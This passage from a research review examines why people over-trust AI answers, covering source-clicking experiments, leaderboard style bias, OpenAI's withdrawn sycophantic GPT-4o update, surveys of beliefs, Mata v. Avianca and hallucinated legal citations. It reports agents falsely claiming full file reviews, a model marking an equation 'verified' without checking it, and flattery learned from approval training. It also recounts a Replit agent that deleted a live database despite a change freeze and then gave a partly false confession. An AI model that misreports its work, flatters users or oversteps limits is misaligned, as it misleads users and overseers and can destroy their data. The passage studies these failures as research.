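In the first row, people agreed more often with wrong answers than with right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot got wrong, so the wrong answers sounded more plausible. The important figures are the changes each feature produced. An explanation increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones by 10 points, but adding an explanation to the sources reversed most of that reduction.

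Of the 308 participants, 189 didn't click on any of the sources. When the assistant was wrong, people who clicked got the question right 37.0% of the time, against 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't click. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. Even they were wrong nearly two-thirds of the time, although the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. If an assistant supplied plausible links to pages it had never opened, the links would still reassure users but wouldn't help them answer correctly.

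Contradictions in the explanations also helped people avoid agreeing with wrong answers. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers with inconsistent explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Because there were only three inconsistent explanations, something else about those questions could have contributed to the difference.

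In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, training on approval made a model's arguments for wrong answers more consistent. If readers use contradictions as a warning of mistakes, developers who train models this way remove that warning without correcting the mistakes.

### Less trust, same reliance

If people rarely open sources, an interface could do more of the checking for them. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes a research tool of the same name that breaks an AI's answer into separate claims and matches each to evidence in a set of scientific papers. The tool marks claims that the papers don't support and points out relevant findings that the answer omits.

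Twenty-six scientists and engineers at NASA edited AI-written drafts about Mars missions, doing one task with PaperTrail and another with an ordinary interface that linked statements to passages in the papers. Their average trust in the language model was 3.68 out of 7 with PaperTrail and 4.22 with the ordinary interface (p = 0.015). But they changed the drafts no more with PaperTrail. On a scale where 1 means the final text is identical to the draft, the averages were 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without it.

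Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that learning a new interface took time and attention that people needed for editing. Participants were supposed to spend about 20 minutes on each task, and rated PaperTrail as harder to use. The researchers also suggest that people trusted the model less but trusted the tool around it more.

The measure of reliance counts edits rather than errors, so someone who checked every claim, found the draft sound and left it alone would score the same as someone who never checked it. The result therefore doesn't prove that people kept mistakes they had noticed. It does show that a fall in reported trust is weak evidence that a warning works, because people can become more sceptical of a text and still hand it in.

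### Claims of work that nobody did

An explanation of a sum is hard to check against the network that produced it. "I have reviewed all the files" is much easier to check, because the software around an AI agent (a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools) logs every file the agent opens. *The Agent Knew* (2026) cites a case from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 Preview, in which the model marked an equation as "computed and verified" although it knew the equation had not been.

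*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The researchers gave 12 models five reviewing jobs, such as checking a billing service for security flaws or a set of mathematical proofs for mistakes. All the files fitted within what each model could read at once, and the prompts did not pressure the models to lie. The researchers then compared each final report with the log. They leniently counted a file as read if even one line unique to it had reached the model.

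The agents left at least one file completely unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs, and they admitted it in only about a fifth of those runs. Unread files would do little harm if the agents disclosed them. The table shows five of the models and the total for all 12. The last three columns cover only incomplete reviews.

| Model | Runs that covered every file | Falsely claimed a full review | Didn't mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
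|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 43% | 74% | 9% | 18% |
| All 12 models | 32% | 53% | 28% | 20% |

In all, 409 runs ended with a false claim of a full review, and 366 runs covered every file. Even if all 366 reported this accurately, more than half of the claims of a full review were false.

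The false claims hid defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files. Agents that covered every file missed 32% of the defects, while agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58%. Those that admitted a gap missed 77%, but their users knew that the rest still needed checking. Requiring agents to share the work with subagents (further copies that each take part of the job) improved coverage, but most of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading.

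Smyth and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that training rewards reports that look successful because a grader who reads only the report can't tell whether the work was finished. OpenAI has given a similar explanation for false claims by its earlier model o3, and responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure. That may have helped with impossible tasks, but the later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews, where the tasks were long but possible.

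These rates don't apply to all work by agents. The researchers made the jobs demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They developed the jobs mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have counted against Anthropic's models. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, decided whether each report amounted to a false claim. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, which was not among the 12 models.

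Evidence from ordinary use is harder to turn into a rate. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) examined 20,574 real sessions between developers and coding agents. Smyth and colleagues report that inaccurate accounts of the agent's own work made up 22.58% of the episodes in which the agent went against what the developer wanted. Because this is a share of failures rather than sessions, it doesn't show how often agents give false reports. Chat logs may also omit something an agent did, which can make an accurate report look false.

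A user can't inspect a network's arithmetic, but when an agent claims to have read every file, a product could list the files it opened next to that claim. People might not look at the list, though, given how few of them clicked on a source.

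## Conversation records, leaderboards and a withdrawn update

People in an experiment know they are being asked to judge each answer, while ordinary users are usually trying to get something done. Chat logs record what users typed but not what they believed, though they do show how assistants refer to sources in everyday use and how often users openly question them. Leaderboard votes show which answers people prefer, and OpenAI has described what happened when it gave users' ratings a larger role in training.

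### Replies to half a million answers

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) studied 489,283 pairs, each an assistant's answer and the user's next message. The pairs come from two public collections. ShareChat contains conversations that users of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity shared publicly between April 2023 and October 2025. WildChat contains ChatGPT conversations up to July 2025 from users who opted in.

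A language model sorted the users' replies into four groups:

- accepting, where the user carries on without questioning the answer
- checking, where the user asks for a source, a justification or confirmation ("Are you sure?")
- challenging, where the user says the answer is wrong or offers a correction
- not qualifying, where the answer made no checkable claim or the reply didn't engage with it

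About three-quarters of the pairs qualified. In those 368,644 pairs, users checked or challenged the answer 28.7% of the time.

The researchers classified the answers by searching for links and for set phrases, such as "research suggests" for an appeal to authority and "may be" for uncertainty. They found that 31.9% of qualifying answers invoked research, reports, experts or another outside authority, while only 1.33% contained a web address. Counting every kind of link or saved source raises the second figure to 1.46%.

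Both figures are rough. A human reviewer checked about 20 of the answers flagged for invoking an authority and agreed with 67% of the flags, which would lower the 31.9% to about 21%. The figure for web addresses depends on what the collections saved. Only 0.5% of the saved answers from Perplexity, a search product, contained a web address, and its users may have seen sources on screen that the records lack. The logs therefore show that assistants often appeal to authority, but they don't show how often users had no link to a source.

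The table shows how much more common checking and challenging were, relative to accepting, when an answer had a particular feature. If 12 users check for every 70 who accept, for example, a ratio of 1.10 raises the 12 to about 13. The researchers adjusted for the topic, the type of request, the position in the conversation, the length of the answer and the model. (For web addresses they adjusted only for the platform, because there were too few cases to adjust for each model version.)

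| Feature of the answer | Checking | Challenging |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain wording | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Confident wording | 0.96 (could be chance) | 1.08 |
| Appeal to authority | 1.18 | 1.07 |
| Suggestion to verify | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Disclaimer | 1.47 | 1.67 |
| Web address | 1.73 | 1.86 |
| Refusal | 1.83 | 2.09 |

Most features were associated with both more checking and more challenging. Only uncertain wording showed a detectable difference between the two, and it was small, with a ratio for checking 6% higher than the ratio for challenging. The difference was clearer in conversations about technical help, where users checked uncertain answers slightly more (ratio 1.08) and challenged them less (0.86).

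In the experiments on wording, an opening such as "I'm not sure" changed people's behaviour much more than this. One likely reason is that the phrase search counted a hedge anywhere in an answer. It flagged 62% of Grok's answers, and a "may be" in the fourth paragraph probably reflects the subject more than the answer's reliability. The log also would not record users opening a search engine in response to a hedge.

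Overall, an answer's features predicted the user's next move poorly, scoring 0.551 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The topic, type of request and position in the conversation predicted it slightly better, at 0.592.

### What "accepting" can hide

A user who moves on to the next question may believe the answer, doubt it privately, or not care whether it is right. Some will have checked it elsewhere. In the warmth experiment by Yazan and colleagues, many participants checked every question on ordinary websites. If they had then typed their next question without comment, they would have appeared in a chat log to accept every answer.

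The classifier also performed worst on this group. The human reviewer agreed with 81% of its "accepting" labels, compared with 89% for checking and 92% for challenging. Only one person reviewed the labels, so it is unknown how often two reviewers would agree. The study also leaves out users who never replied, who may have been satisfied or given up on the assistant.

Biswas and Lin didn't assess whether the answers were right, so the 71.3% acceptance rate can't measure overreliance. Whether that rate is too high or too low depends on how often the assistant is right.

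The ratios in the table don't show cause and effect either. Answers with links received more scrutiny, but the links may not have caused it. A user who already doubts an answer may ask for a source, receive a link and keep arguing. Answers with a visible reasoning trace were challenged more in ShareChat (1.50) and less in WildChat (0.86). The traces probably didn't have opposite effects on the two sets of readers. The collections differ in their users, models and saved data, and any of these differences could produce the reversal.

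Some conversations also involve more questioning throughout, because of the user or the task. A user who had just questioned one answer was 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the next. When the researchers compared turns within the same conversation, that figure fell to between −3 and +8 points, depending on the method and the length of the conversations. If an assistant hedges more in conversations with more questioning, hedging will appear to prompt questions even if it has no effect.

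### How far length and layout sway a vote

Votes show users' preferences more explicitly than follow-up messages do. On Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, users choose between answers from two models. The site ranks the models with the Bradley-Terry formula, using a strength for each model where a reward model would use a reward for each answer.

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains how the site's researchers added style to this formula:

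P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))

Here s is a model's strength, and each z is the difference between the two answers in one feature (length in tokens, or the number of lists, headings or bold passages). The researchers divided each difference by the two answers' total, so 20 extra tokens count for much more when the other answer has 20 tokens than when it has 500. They then put the features on a common scale. Each γ is the effect of one feature on the vote, and the regression estimates it together with the models' strengths.

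| Features included | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Layout only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

When two models are equally strong, a one-unit advantage in length raises a model's chance of winning from 50% to 56%, and a one-unit advantage in lists raises it to just under 51%. Lists seem to matter more when the regression omits length, presumably because long answers tend to contain more lists.

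This looks like the opposite of what Bharadwaj and colleagues found in their audit, where people liked lists and disliked padding. But they tried to hold the content fixed, which Arena doesn't do. LMSYS warns that longer answers may also be better, for example because they work through a problem step by step. Some short answers may be refusals. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* examined votes between GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and noted that GPT-4o mini often used lists and line breaks, but also that Claude refused slightly too often. Some of the 0.249 therefore probably reflects a preference for fuller answers, or for getting an answer at all.

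Adjusting for all four features changed the rankings considerably. These are some of the moves on the overall leaderboard of August 2024:

| Model | Original rank | Rank with style control |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |

The two "mini" models fell below most of the larger ones, which is closer to what people expected. That makes the adjustment plausible, but it could also have discounted some real quality. If a model gets more answers right because it writes out its working, a correction for length removes part of that improvement from its score.

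Arena's later analysis, *Sentiment Control*, also included the number of emojis in each answer and its tone, which a language model labelled. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. Arena suggests that this is because some users ask the chatbot to "roast" them. If so, part of the apparent preference for emotion reflects users' requests. This analysis is also observational, so the positive answers may have been better in other ways too.

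LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers April to July 2025, describes the style coefficients as fairly stable over time, so these preferences seem to last. But they vary by task. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site stopped applying style control to its search leaderboard by default in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there.

### A Llama version tuned for votes

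In April 2025, Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) announced Llama 4 Maverick and cited an LMArena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version". That score put the experimental version in second place, but Meta released a different version for download.

LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), it called the model "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and criticised Meta for not making this clearer. It also changed its policies. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules hadn't specifically forbidden customised versions and that the model's name included the word "Experimental".

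The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the published contests contained long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. With style control, the experimental version fell from second place to fifth. The standard version, which LMArena added a few days later, ranked 32nd.

With style control, the experimental version fell by only three places. It should have fallen to about the same place as the standard version if the two had differed only in length and markdown and style control had removed the whole advantage. The regression may have missed other parts of the style, such as enthusiasm and emojis, and the version dropped when Arena adjusted for those as well. Meta's tuning may also have improved the content of the answers. Ranks exaggerate the gap somewhat, because the differences in score between models are often marginal, according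 to The Decoder.

The case suggests that a developer can climb many places on a leaderboard by tuning a model to win votes. It doesn't show that voters were misled about any fact, since nobody checked which of the winning answers were wrong. The clearest risk was that people choosing a model could have taken one version's score as evidence about another.

### Is a preference for style an error?

Voting for numbered steps is reasonable if the voter finds them easier to follow, but it is an error if the voter takes them as a sign that the answer is accurate. The vote looks the same in both cases, so the regression can measure how much voters favour lists but not why.

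In May 2026, Arena found that voters in one type of contest favoured the answer on the left of the screen. Position doesn't make an answer more useful, so this is plainly a bias, and Arena corrected for it by adding another term to the regression. Treating length or layout in the same way assumes that they are equally irrelevant to quality, which will often be false. A ranking without style control better predicts which model people will enjoy using, while a ranking with it is probably a better, though imperfect, guide to substance.

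Researchers could separate preference from error by telling some voters which answers are correct before they vote. If long wrong answers then lose their advantage, voters had been mistaking length for accuracy. If voters still choose the longer of two correct answers, they probably like longer answers. Evidence already suggests that confident wording misleads people. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, workers missed the most mistakes in assertive answers, even when their task was to find mistakes.

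### The update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's background instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

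The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT answers. OpenAI believes that, together, the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier, shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

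Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but two changes can together reward flattery over honesty even if neither does so alone. Suppose an honest correction normally earns 0.4 points more than a flattering reply, and each of two changes reduces this lead by 0.25. With either change alone, the correction still earns 0.15 more, but with both, the flattering reply earns 0.10 more. OpenAI may also have missed increases in sycophancy when it tested the changes separately, because its launch process had no test for it.

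In the tests OpenAI did have, the automated evaluations generally looked fine, and the small share of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about the change in tone and style, though they didn't specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI chose the favourable results over these impressions and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

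The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem because it relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, which measured much the same kind of approval that the new reward encouraged. A model that had learned to please people would probably do well on it. In the controlled experiments on agreement, people also gave higher ratings to replies that took their side.

The episode resembles a natural experiment, because the model changed for a very large number of people within two days and then changed back. It fits the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that sycophancy will be worse when users rate answers to their own prompts. But to isolate the effect of the thumbs ratings, OpenAI would have to train versions with different combinations of the changes and measure sycophancy in each. Testing every combination of just three changes would take eight versions. The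 company calls its explanation an early assessment, and neither post gives figures for sycophancy before, during or after the update.

The posts also don't show how many users believed the flattery. Some clearly noticed it, since user feedback helped lead to the withdrawal. A milder change, or one that agreed with users in a neutral tone, might have drawn fewer complaints and lasted longer.

### Changes to testing and tone

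After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and treat issues such as hallucination, deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers, try some models with volunteers first, and announce even subtle updates. In its first post, OpenAI promised to favour long-term satisfaction when using feedback. This resembles collecting ratings after the outcome, which worked well in the shopping experiment, although users can stay satisfied with wrong advice for months.

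In the same post, the company promised a choice of default personalities, saying that no single one could suit 500 million weekly users. People could then choose a tone they like, but the warmth experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that their choice may also affect the accuracy of the answers. *A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (2026), a paper on controlling chatbots' style, also cites evidence that changing a model's style can affect its performance. A company that offers several personalities would therefore need to test each one for accuracy and sycophancy, especially the warmest, which may attract many users who are upset.

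Leaderboards have also begun to measure more than preference. In June 2026, Arena introduced a ranking of AI agents based on signs from real sessions, such as whether users download an agent's files or have to correct the agent. In October it added an Alignment Index, which counts failures such as false attribution and claims to have completed work that the agent didn't finish. Preference votes may not reflect either failure, because the user may not know that anything is wrong.

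## Surveys and incidents: how people think the answers are made

A user's idea of what a chatbot does partly determines how they interpret the sentence "I checked the sources." Someone who thinks it looks up stored answers has less reason to doubt that sentence than someone who knows a model can write it without checking anything. Pollsters have asked people directly what they think chatbots do, and court records and press reports show what a few people concluded when an answer turned out to be false.

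### What Americans think a chatbot is doing

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, and Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 American adults and published the full data. Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, analysed the questions about chatbots, including one about what the system is doing when it responds to a prompt.

| Answer chosen | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
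| Guessing what words should come next, from learned patterns | 28% |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Relaying an answer that a person writes in the background | 6% |

Most people (86%) knew that chatbots write and answer questions in text, but only 39% knew that AI learns to write by reading huge amounts of text. Another 33% thought that programmers had written rules for it. About half (51%) knew that AI "hallucination" means making things up.

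The shares in the table add up to 100%, so people apparently had to pick one option, and none of the four mentioned searching the web. "Guessing" may also sound too unflattering to someone who finds the AI's answers useful. The survey is therefore better evidence that few people picture word prediction than that nearly half have a definite theory about databases.

Using chatbots doesn't seem to correct the misunderstanding. Among regular users, 27% chose word prediction and 44% chose the database. Users were also slightly less likely than non-users to know what hallucination means (49% against 52%). These differences are too small to interpret, because the margin of error is 3.2 points for the whole sample and would be nearly 6 for the roughly 30% who use chatbots at least sometimes. Frequent users did better on the question about how AI learns to write, but they may have known more about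 technology to begin with.

### When "looking it up" is partly right

Many assistants now search the web. The consumer organisation Which? found in September 2025 that 47% of UK adults had used ChatGPT to search the internet. In the US, EMARKETER's *ChatGPT leads as 49% of Americans adopt AI, changing search habits* reports a 2026 Pew survey in which employed adults' most common reason for using chatbots was to search for information, at 42%. Some people who chose the database answer may have been loosely describing a web search they had seen an assistant do.

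They would still be wrong about the last step, because the model writes the answer even when it has search results. In November 2026 a Guardian report, quoted by guestposter (2026) in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?*, described a senior English prosecutor who had cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court. The newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI response generated during an internet search. Specialist tools also hallucinate. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17–33% in legal research systems that retrieve documents before answering. Those systems may have improved since, but users who correctly believe that a product searches can still trust its answers too much.

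### Did the style cause these beliefs?

These surveys can't settle that question because, unlike the experiments on wording, they didn't vary the style of the answers. Habit is at least as good an explanation, since people have typed questions into search engines for decades and received pages that already existed.

The Searchlight data count slightly against style as the main cause. If an assistant's fluent, encyclopedic manner made people think its answers came from a database, regular users should believe this most often. But people who rarely or never use chatbots chose the database explanation about as often as regular users did. This is weak evidence, since regular users could also learn things from experience that offset the effect of style.

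There is less evidence about whether users think a chatbot understands them. *Close encounters of the AI kind* (Rainie, 2025) reports that 65% of American users of language models had held a back-and-forth spoken conversation with one. In the same survey of 500 users, 39% used the models for information about physical or mental health (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2025). Both figures measure how people use chatbots, and a person can talk to a chatbot without believing that it understands them.

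### Mata v. Avianca

In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, Judge Castel (2023) describes a lawyer, Steven Schwartz, who explained under oath that he had "falsely assumed" ChatGPT "was like a super search engine". Schwartz represented Roberto Mata, who was suing the airline Avianca over a knee injury from a serving cart. Avianca argued that Mata had sued too late. Schwartz needed federal cases, but his firm's research service gave him only limited access to them, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used before.

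Schwartz first asked ChatGPT to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit. It gave some general background and then stated that the limit was paused, citing no cases. When he followed up with requests such as "show me more cases", ChatGPT described cases that did not exist. Unlike a search engine, a chatbot does not return an empty page when there is nothing to find, so the user learns that nothing exists only if the model writes so.

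The invented cases had the form of real ones. Schwartz later pointed to their captions, judges from the correct places and detailed facts. But in *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, a claim over the death of George Varghese turns into a complaint by Anish Varghese that the airline kept him off an overbooked flight. Castel called the legal analysis "gibberish". Another invented decision cites itself as precedent. Peter LoDuca, the colleague who signed the filing, had read none of the cases and had checked the text mainly for "flow" and grammar.

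At some point Schwartz asked ChatGPT, "Is Varghese a real case", and whether the others were fake. ChatGPT replied that the cases were real and that he could find them in the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. The usual account, as in the encyclopedia entry *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*, is that he asked before the lawyers gave the court copies of the cases. Schwartz's first affidavit gave the same impression. In his second statement, he said that he had asked only after the court threatened sanctions, when he already suspected the truth, and that the false answer confirmed his suspicion. Castel treated the conflicting accounts as evidence of bad faith.

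The most quoted part of the story is therefore poor evidence that a chatbot's reassurance fooled anyone. There is better evidence that Schwartz had earlier misunderstood how ChatGPT produces its answers. He had failed to find *Varghese* himself, and the airline's lawyers had reported that they couldn't find most of the cases. He testified that he had thought, "ChatGPT is finding that case somewhere. Maybe it's unpublished." Someone who thinks ChatGPT is a search engine could conclude that other databases simply lack the case. But Schwartz had an obvious interest in appearing deceived, and Castel did not believe that he had suspected nothing until May. The lawyers and their firm had to pay $5,000 and write to their client and to the judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions.

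Castel attached the fake *Varghese* opinion to his own. According to the UNC Law Library, Westlaw and Lexis both imported the fake opinion's full text, with working links, and took a few days to remove it. During that time, a search could have found the case in the two databases that ChatGPT had named.

### The Replit agent's confession

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, a company whose software writes and runs code from plain-language instructions. He had declared a freeze on changes, but the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). When Lemkin questioned it, the agent replied with a confession, not all of which was true.

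| What the agent wrote | What other evidence shows |
|---|---|
| It had deleted the database without permission | Replit's chief executive confirmed that the agent deleted the data |
| A rollback could not restore the data | The rollback worked |
| It had "destroyed months of work in seconds" | Lemkin had been working with the agent for nine days |
| It had "panicked" when queries came back empty | Nothing published supports this except the agent's own text |

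The figure of nine days comes from a Fast Company article quoted in the Spanish blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, which adds that Replit recovered the data. LatestLY quotes Lemkin's own correction that "Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work".

The false claim about the rollback mattered most, because a user who believed it might have given up on data that could still be recovered. The agent was freely admitting fault when it made the claim, which may have made the claim easier to believe. Lemkin told Fortune that he now knew better and would have challenged what the agent told him. He also concluded that all AIs "lie", though Fortune's report is also consistent with the agent lacking information about the recovery options.

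Several news reports treated the agent's statements about itself as testimony. Fortune wrote that it "admitted" to panicking, and Tom's Hardware used the same verb. A headline in SFist (2025) stated as fact that the agent panics. The Stack was more careful and wrote that it was "claiming" to have panicked.

The agent had different grounds for different parts of its confession. It could probably read the commands it had run, since an agent's past actions are normally part of the text it works from, but it had no such record of panic. On the role-play account described earlier, "I panicked" is what a contrite employee would plausibly say next, and the experiments on self-explanations give further reason not to take it literally. The statement could still contain some truth if empty query results did come just before the deletion. But The Stack notes that Lemkin didn't publish his exact prompts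 or the whole sequence of events, so outsiders can't check that.

### Apologies for things that never happened

The blog AI Weirdness tested whether ChatGPT's admissions of error are reliable by complaining, in new conversations with no history, about advice it had never given. The blogger said that ChatGPT had recommended a giraffe as chief executive and that the giraffe now spent its days eating leaves. ChatGPT apologised and said it had relied too heavily on "superficial traits" such as height and hair.

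In a less absurd but more telling test, ChatGPT was accused of giving bad advice on when to plant radishes. Its reply attributed the mistake to generic timing better suited to tomatoes and beans, and included an apology and a promise to do better. A gardener would have found this believable, but ChatGPT had never given the advice, and both the apology and the diagnosis came from the complaint.

These examples show that a chatbot can give a specific, self-critical explanation for something that never happened, so a journalist who quotes a chatbot on why it went wrong needs a log or other record before printing the reason as fact. The examples are a blogger's and use leading questions, so they don't show how often a chatbot would do this, and a current model might more often point out that it has no record of the earlier conversation.

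Asking more than once is an easy first check, since conflicting explanations can't all be right. Briefly's *Why You Can't Trust a Chatbot to Talk About Itself* mentions that xAI's Grok gave conflicting accounts of itself.

### Counting invented citations

Since *Mata*, courts have caught many more people filing invented cases. The most widely used count is Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on AI-generated falsehoods, plus a few where AI use was only alleged. By 23 November 2026 it contained 2,334 cases (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). There were 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin credits better models and tools for most of the decline, and doesn't think the total is large, "all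 things considered".

Some of the decline may disappear as Charlotin adds older decisions to the database. It listed 1,455 cases on 17 May, 879 more than about six months earlier. If the second quarter's cases were spread evenly across it, the quarterly figures account for only about 700 of these. The other 175 or so were probably older decisions that Charlotin found later, and the counts for the latest quarters may grow in the same way.

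The number also varies by source. In early June 2026, according to the UNC Law Library, Charlotin's database held 1,058 American cases, while Lexis had put warnings on 889 and Westlaw on 797. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate list, which reached 100 entries in October. Lee (2026) warns in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that the list includes suspected and disputed cases, and that an entry doesn't establish that anyone used AI.

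These counts don't give a rate, because nobody knows how many filings people wrote with AI or how many fakes went unnoticed. The database's count of 2,334 would mean a rate of about 0.2% if courts had received a million AI-assisted filings and caught every one that contained an invented case. It would mean about 23% if they had received 100,000 and caught one fake in ten.

Comparisons between groups have the same problem. In Lee's list, 64% of entries involve people representing themselves and 18% involve lawyers, but judges may check the first group's citations more often. Stanford CIS, a research centre, examined 114 American cases involving lawyers and found that 90% of the firms were small or solo practices. Small firms may be less careful, large firms may catch more mistakes before filing, or the figure may partly reflect how common small firms are.

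Researchers can measure how often models produce fake citations if they give each model the same prompts. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight models that had each been the free default in ChatGPT, and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25% were fake for early GPT-3.5 models, 1.23% for the best GPT-4o version and 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. If errors are independent, a document with ten citations would contain at least one fake 12% of the time at the GPT-4o rate and 49% of the time at the GPT-5.1 rate. The researchers counted only cases that didn't exist or whose names and references didn't match, so these rates exclude real cases cited for something they don't hold.

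Even a perfect count of fake citations wouldn't show what the people who filed them believed. Some people who represent themselves don't know that a chatbot can invent a case. But lawyers have told courts that they were short of time, and a lawyer who doesn't check citations for that reason may know how the answer was made.
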